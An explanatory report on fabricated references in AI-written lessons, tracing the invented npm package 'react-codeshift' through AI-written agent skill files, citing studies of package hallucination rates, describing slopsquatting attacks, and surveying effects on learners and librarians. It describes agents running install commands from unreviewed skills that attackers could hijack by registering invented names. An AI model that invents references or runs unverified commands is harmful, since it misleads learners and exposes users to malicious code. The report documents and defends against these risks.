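Detecting an increase in the fabrication rate from 40% to 42% would take about 9,500 references per version, or more if references from the same answer tend to be wrong together. Training each version three times would take 15 runs of roughly 2,700 hours each on an Nvidia H100 chip. At $2.50 an hour, all 15 would cost about $100,000. The separate run on repetition and the post-training would add to this.

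If the models trained on 0.4% and 2% fabricated references fabricated no more than the 0% model, developers would have little reason to filter out such references to prevent fabrication, though they might still filter them to keep out false claims. An increase at 0.4% would justify checking references before training. If fabrication increased only at 50%, the main risk would be to developers who train on large amounts of unchecked AI-written teaching material.

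Models probably remember the last text they were trained on better than earlier text, so this design is likely to exaggerate any effect. Finding no effect would therefore be fairly convincing, but an increase would need to be confirmed in a model trained from scratch.

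## What fabricated references do to learners, libraries and software users

The best-traced fabricated reference in technical training material is `react-codeshift`, the name of a software package. It appeared in instruction files for AI coding agents, and 237 code repositories mentioned it before anyone had published a package with that name. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen traced the name to its source and registered it in January 2026 with a harmless placeholder, so that no attacker could register it.

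### How one invented name spread

JavaScript programmers share packages through a public registry, npm. The command `npx` fetches a package from it and runs it in one step. Two real packages rewrite old code automatically. `jscodeshift` is a general tool from Facebook, and `react-codemod` is a set of rules for React, a library for building web pages. The invented name joins the start of `react-codemod` to the end of `jscodeshift`, and it sounds like a package a React programmer would expect to exist.

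Eriksen found the earliest use in a commit (a saved set of changes) dated 17 October 2025. The commit added 47 AI-written instruction files, called skills, to the repository wshobson/agents, apparently without human review. At least two of them included instructions for agents to run `npx react-codeshift`.

The invented name then spread through copying. About 100 of the repositories are forks that kept the file in its original place. One user copied it into more than 30 other repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. Another person replaced `npx` with a different command, `bunx`, but kept the invented name. The 237 repositories therefore contain copies of one mistake. Many of their owners may never have used the file, because forking a repository copies everything in it.

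The downloads suggest that some agents tried to run the package. npm recorded about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen registered it, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. According to Eriksen, an unused new package gets 60 to 100 downloads from mirrors and security scanners on its first day and none afterwards, so the later 12 came from agents following the file.

This is plausible, but 12 downloads can't prove it. npm's *numeric precision matters*, a 2014 explanation of the download figures, lists build servers and robots among the sources of downloads. A late scanner or a curious programmer would look the same as an agent in the figures. The figures can also be too low, because npm doesn't count a repeat run that uses a copy already on the computer. Registering a few packages with random names on the same day would have shown how many downloads a package gets when no file mentions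 it.

The source file now seems to be correct, as a later security report by Tessl shows it running the real `jscodeshift`. The file is widely used. Claude Marketplaces' *React Modernization*, a page in an independent directory of skills, lists 12,700 installs. The page doesn't show how many of them date from before the correction, and the correction doesn't reach copies whose owners never update them.

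Wrong package names are common in ordinary documentation too. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen reports registering 128 unpublished package names that appeared in commands in documentation and scripts. They drew 121,539 downloads in seven months, and three names accounted for 79% of the total. Scanners might account for up to a tenth of the downloads if each package had one release. The most popular name, `openapi-generator-cli`, is a shortened form of a real package, `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli`, so the reference is corrupted, not fabricated. It had 3,994 downloads in one week, more than 200 times the daily rate of `react-codeshift`. Eriksen doesn't establish who wrote each command, but many look like human shorthand for real tools.

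### How often models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples (*We Have a Package for You!*, USENIX Security 2025). On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

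In April 2026, Aleksandr Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The table shows the share of package mentions that were invented, as reported in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026).

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
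| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

Across the five models, 2.15% to 3.39% of answers contained at least one invented package. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, did about as well as the others, though smaller open models may do worse. The test did not include flagship models of late 2026 or agents that can look packages up.

Earlier versions of the paper gave higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%. Churilov replaced them in November 2026 after checking every name against the live registries. The largest correction concerned Python packages whose name differs from the one used in code. For example, a programmer installs `scikit-image` but writes `import skimage`. The earlier versions treated unmatched names as fabricated, so they counted correct import lines like this one as inventions.

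All five models invented the same 104 names (127 in the earlier versions). More than half of the 104 are one character away from a real package. Churilov suggests that tutorials and documentation may be partly responsible, because they often call a package by an informal name and several developers train on the same pages. If so, many models learn the same error from loose naming in teaching material. Nobody has tested this by searching a corpus for the names.

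These rates come from answers to programming questions, not from lessons. Invented packages are easier to find than invented papers because an author who runs every command before publishing should catch most of the packages.

### When somebody registers the name

When a lesson names a package that nobody has published, the command to install it fails and the reader loses a few minutes. But if an attacker later registers the name, the same command succeeds and runs the attacker's code, which can steal passwords and access keys. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

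Registration of invented package names seems to be rare so far. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25, or roughly 1%, were registered within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Others may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also register names, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

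Churilov's list of shared names was public by accident for most of that time. One of the 104 names on it gained an owner, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others, so publication made no visible difference. But with so few registrations, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

In a larger attack in August 2026, somebody published almost 800 malicious npm packages in two days. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) links their plausible names to AI hallucinations, but a plausible name is not evidence that a model ever suggested it. Invented skills give attackers a similar opportunity. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers ask an agent to recommend and install a skill, and the agent names one that does not exist.

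Checking that a package exists is not enough, because it may be an attacker's package or a harmless one with a misleading name. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a model that suggests `pip install tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. The command works, but it installs an unrelated program for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012, instead of the right package, `tabula-py`. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found many such cases among models that run on a user's own computer. In half of the 179 cases where its checker flagged a package name, the name was in the registry but looked suspicious or belonged to the wrong package.

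A reader should check both the registry and the publisher before installing anything. The safest way is to copy the install command from the project's own website and confirm that the registry entry names the same publisher. A package that appeared last month under an unknown name is suspicious if the lesson describes a well-established tool. For `npx` commands, the `--no-install` option makes the command fail unless the package is already on the computer. Maintainers should review skills as carefully as program code, since an agent may run whatever the skills contain.

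### Whether learners notice errors

No one seems to have tested experimentally how fabricated references in lessons affect learners. The closest evidence is about factual errors made by chatbots that teach.

Tiffany Li and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific errors. Their 177 participants could consult an online textbook and search the web, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Participants who encountered the errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made no errors.

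In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which does not help a beginner. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. People with little prior knowledge suffered a larger drop in accuracy, and non-native speakers of English were less likely to report errors. The paper describes its design as quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The planted errors also concerned the exact topics of the practice problems, which makes a large effect more likely.

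Two studies of mathematics learning found much less harm. *When LLMs Hallucinate*, by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. Across twelve problems, one group received correct feedback, one received feedback that was wrong half the time, one received only wrong feedback, and one received none. Learners who received only wrong feedback still improved more than those who received none. They also spent longer on the problems and reported more confusion, probably because they noticed the errors and worked the problems out. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly more than the group without feedback. Real lessons are more like that group's feedback, with mistakes scattered among sound material. An earlier experiment, *Math Education with Large Language Models*, by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, found that wrong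 explanations helped learners more than seeing only the correct answer, but less than correct explanations did.

The results are compatible if errors do harm mainly when learners miss them. Nagashima et al. (2026) point to research in which students understood a concept better after finding and correcting mistakes in a worked solution. A fabricated reference is unlikely to have this benefit because learners can't tell from a well-formed reference that the article doesn't exist, whereas someone working through a maths problem can see that the feedback doesn't make sense. However, a reference doesn't teach a method, so a fabricated one attached to correct advice should not lower learners' scores on practice problems.

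A fabricated reference may affect how much readers trust the advice it accompanies. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust, even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have reduced their trust, but people who were already doubtful may also have been more likely to check. A fabricated reference would presumably have the same effect as a random one on anyone who doesn't look it up.

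Warning learners about errors helps only somewhat. A follow-up study by Li, Song and colleagues, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), found that learners accepted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Shorter answers made logical errors easier to spot, but people did not consult other sources more often. A general notice that "AI may have made mistakes in this course" might similarly make readers more doubtful of both sound and unsound references.

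Real teaching systems can also make far fewer errors than researchers planted in these experiments. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports five factual errors in 3,617 messages that an AI tutor drafted for British pupils, or about 0.1%. In *Next-Gen Education* (2025), a study of AI-written lessons in two computing courses, instructors informally reviewed all the material and found fewer than ten inaccuracies. More than 35% of the students said they had never seen one. Neither result measures the error rate for references, which models get wrong much more often than well-known facts.

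Researchers also don't know how much it helps to tell students that an expert has checked the material. According to *Verified, not generated* (2026), earlier work had not varied and measured who checks AI-written study material or whether students know about the checking.

### Time spent looking for works that do not exist

Searching for a nonexistent book often takes longer than searching for a real one, because the search ends only when somebody decides to give up. Librarians do much of this work.

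One fabricated reading list can reach many libraries at once. In 2025, special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a summer reading list that a freelance writer had produced with AI and not checked. It included invented titles under the names of real authors. 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI Hallucinated Books* reports that Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, had been receiving requests for nonexistent books since late 2022, but that patrons began asking for the same invented titles after the list appeared. A popular course with a fabricated reading list could have a similar effect, though no such case seems to be on record.

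The requests have continued as people have learned about the problem. A librarian writing in Information Today in March 2026 had expected them to decline but still received them, including some that named journals that do not exist. Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, told WKAR (2026) that before ChatGPT, a citation from a patron almost certainly led to a real work, even if it was hard to obtain. That is no longer true, and Marcyk finds that fabricated citations have become harder to spot.

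No library seems to have published a count of the hours its staff lose searching for fabricated references. In the GHOSTCITE audit of research papers, checking a flagged reference took about an hour. A library that spent an hour on one request a week for a nonexistent work would lose about 50 hours a year. The figure could be far lower for an experienced librarian who recognises the signs, or higher at a university where many students use chatbots for assignments.

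Retraction Watch reports that a librarian, Waite, became suspicious of a paper in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, searched for all 14 of its references and found that 12 did not exist. The author, reviewers and editors had not done this check. The author said the list had been submitted in error and supplied a second, which contained more nonexistent works. The works in the third list were real.

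Libraries may also supply AI-written books. Emily Zerrener and colleagues at Salisbury University described buying such material by accident. Ball (2026), in *“AI slop” in Library Databases*, raises a harder case, in which a book comes with a database the library pays for and no librarian selects it. Students may reasonably take its inclusion in the database as a sign of quality. AI-written books don't necessarily contain fabricated references, but librarians who didn't select a book have had no occasion to check.

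### What readers lose when the lesson is correct

Suppose that drawing arrows does help beginners learn vector search. A student who followed the advice that the invented lesson credits to Okonjo and Reyle would then benefit. But a teacher who wanted to know how much it helps, whether the benefit lasts or which exercises to use couldn't look this up, because the cited paper doesn't exist. The same reference would appear beside the advice if it were wrong, so it doesn't help the teacher judge whether the advice is right.

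A reader who does look for the article and cannot find it may draw the wrong conclusion. A beginner might assume it is behind a paywall and go on trusting it. Someone who realises it was invented might reject the good advice along with it.

References also show students where to go next after, say, a one-hour introduction to vector search. The essays by chemistry students at the University of Michigan suggest that fabrication does the most damage where students need this guidance. References to well-known general journals such as *Nature* were more likely to be accurate than those to the specialist chemistry journals central to the courses. One student found that none of the cited papers existed, could not find similar ones and had to start the search again.

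The University of Michigan Library also reports that many students benefited by becoming more critical. They began comparing records across databases and reading abstracts to see whether a source was relevant. But their assignment centered on checking sources, and a person learning alone from an online course has no such support.

### The case for not worrying much

Most readers never open a reference, so most will never discover that one doesn't exist. Over one month, readers of English Wikipedia clicked on a reference in about one of every 300 page views. If people read tutorials the same way, 10,000 views of a lesson would produce around 30 clicks on references. If one of the lesson's ten references were fabricated, it would get about three of those clicks.

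Many fabricated references probably accompany true statements, since models reproduce common facts more reliably than the details of the papers behind them. Most students would learn the same things from such a lesson if the reference were removed. This resembles the objection that many fabricated references in research papers are incidental.

The argument that fabricated references do little harm is largely right for casual readers of an introductory lesson, but it is a weaker reason to leave the references in. Readers who don't open a reference may still trust the text more because it is there. Nobody has measured how many fabricated references support true statements, and readers can't tell which ones do. The few people who open references probably include teachers, translators and other authors, whose mistakes spread to more people than a casual reader's.

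The argument fails for software packages. People run an install command because the rest of the lesson won't work without it, and an agent may run it without anyone reading it. Someone with only an hour to check a course should start with those commands, then look up the sources for any advice readers are likely to act on.
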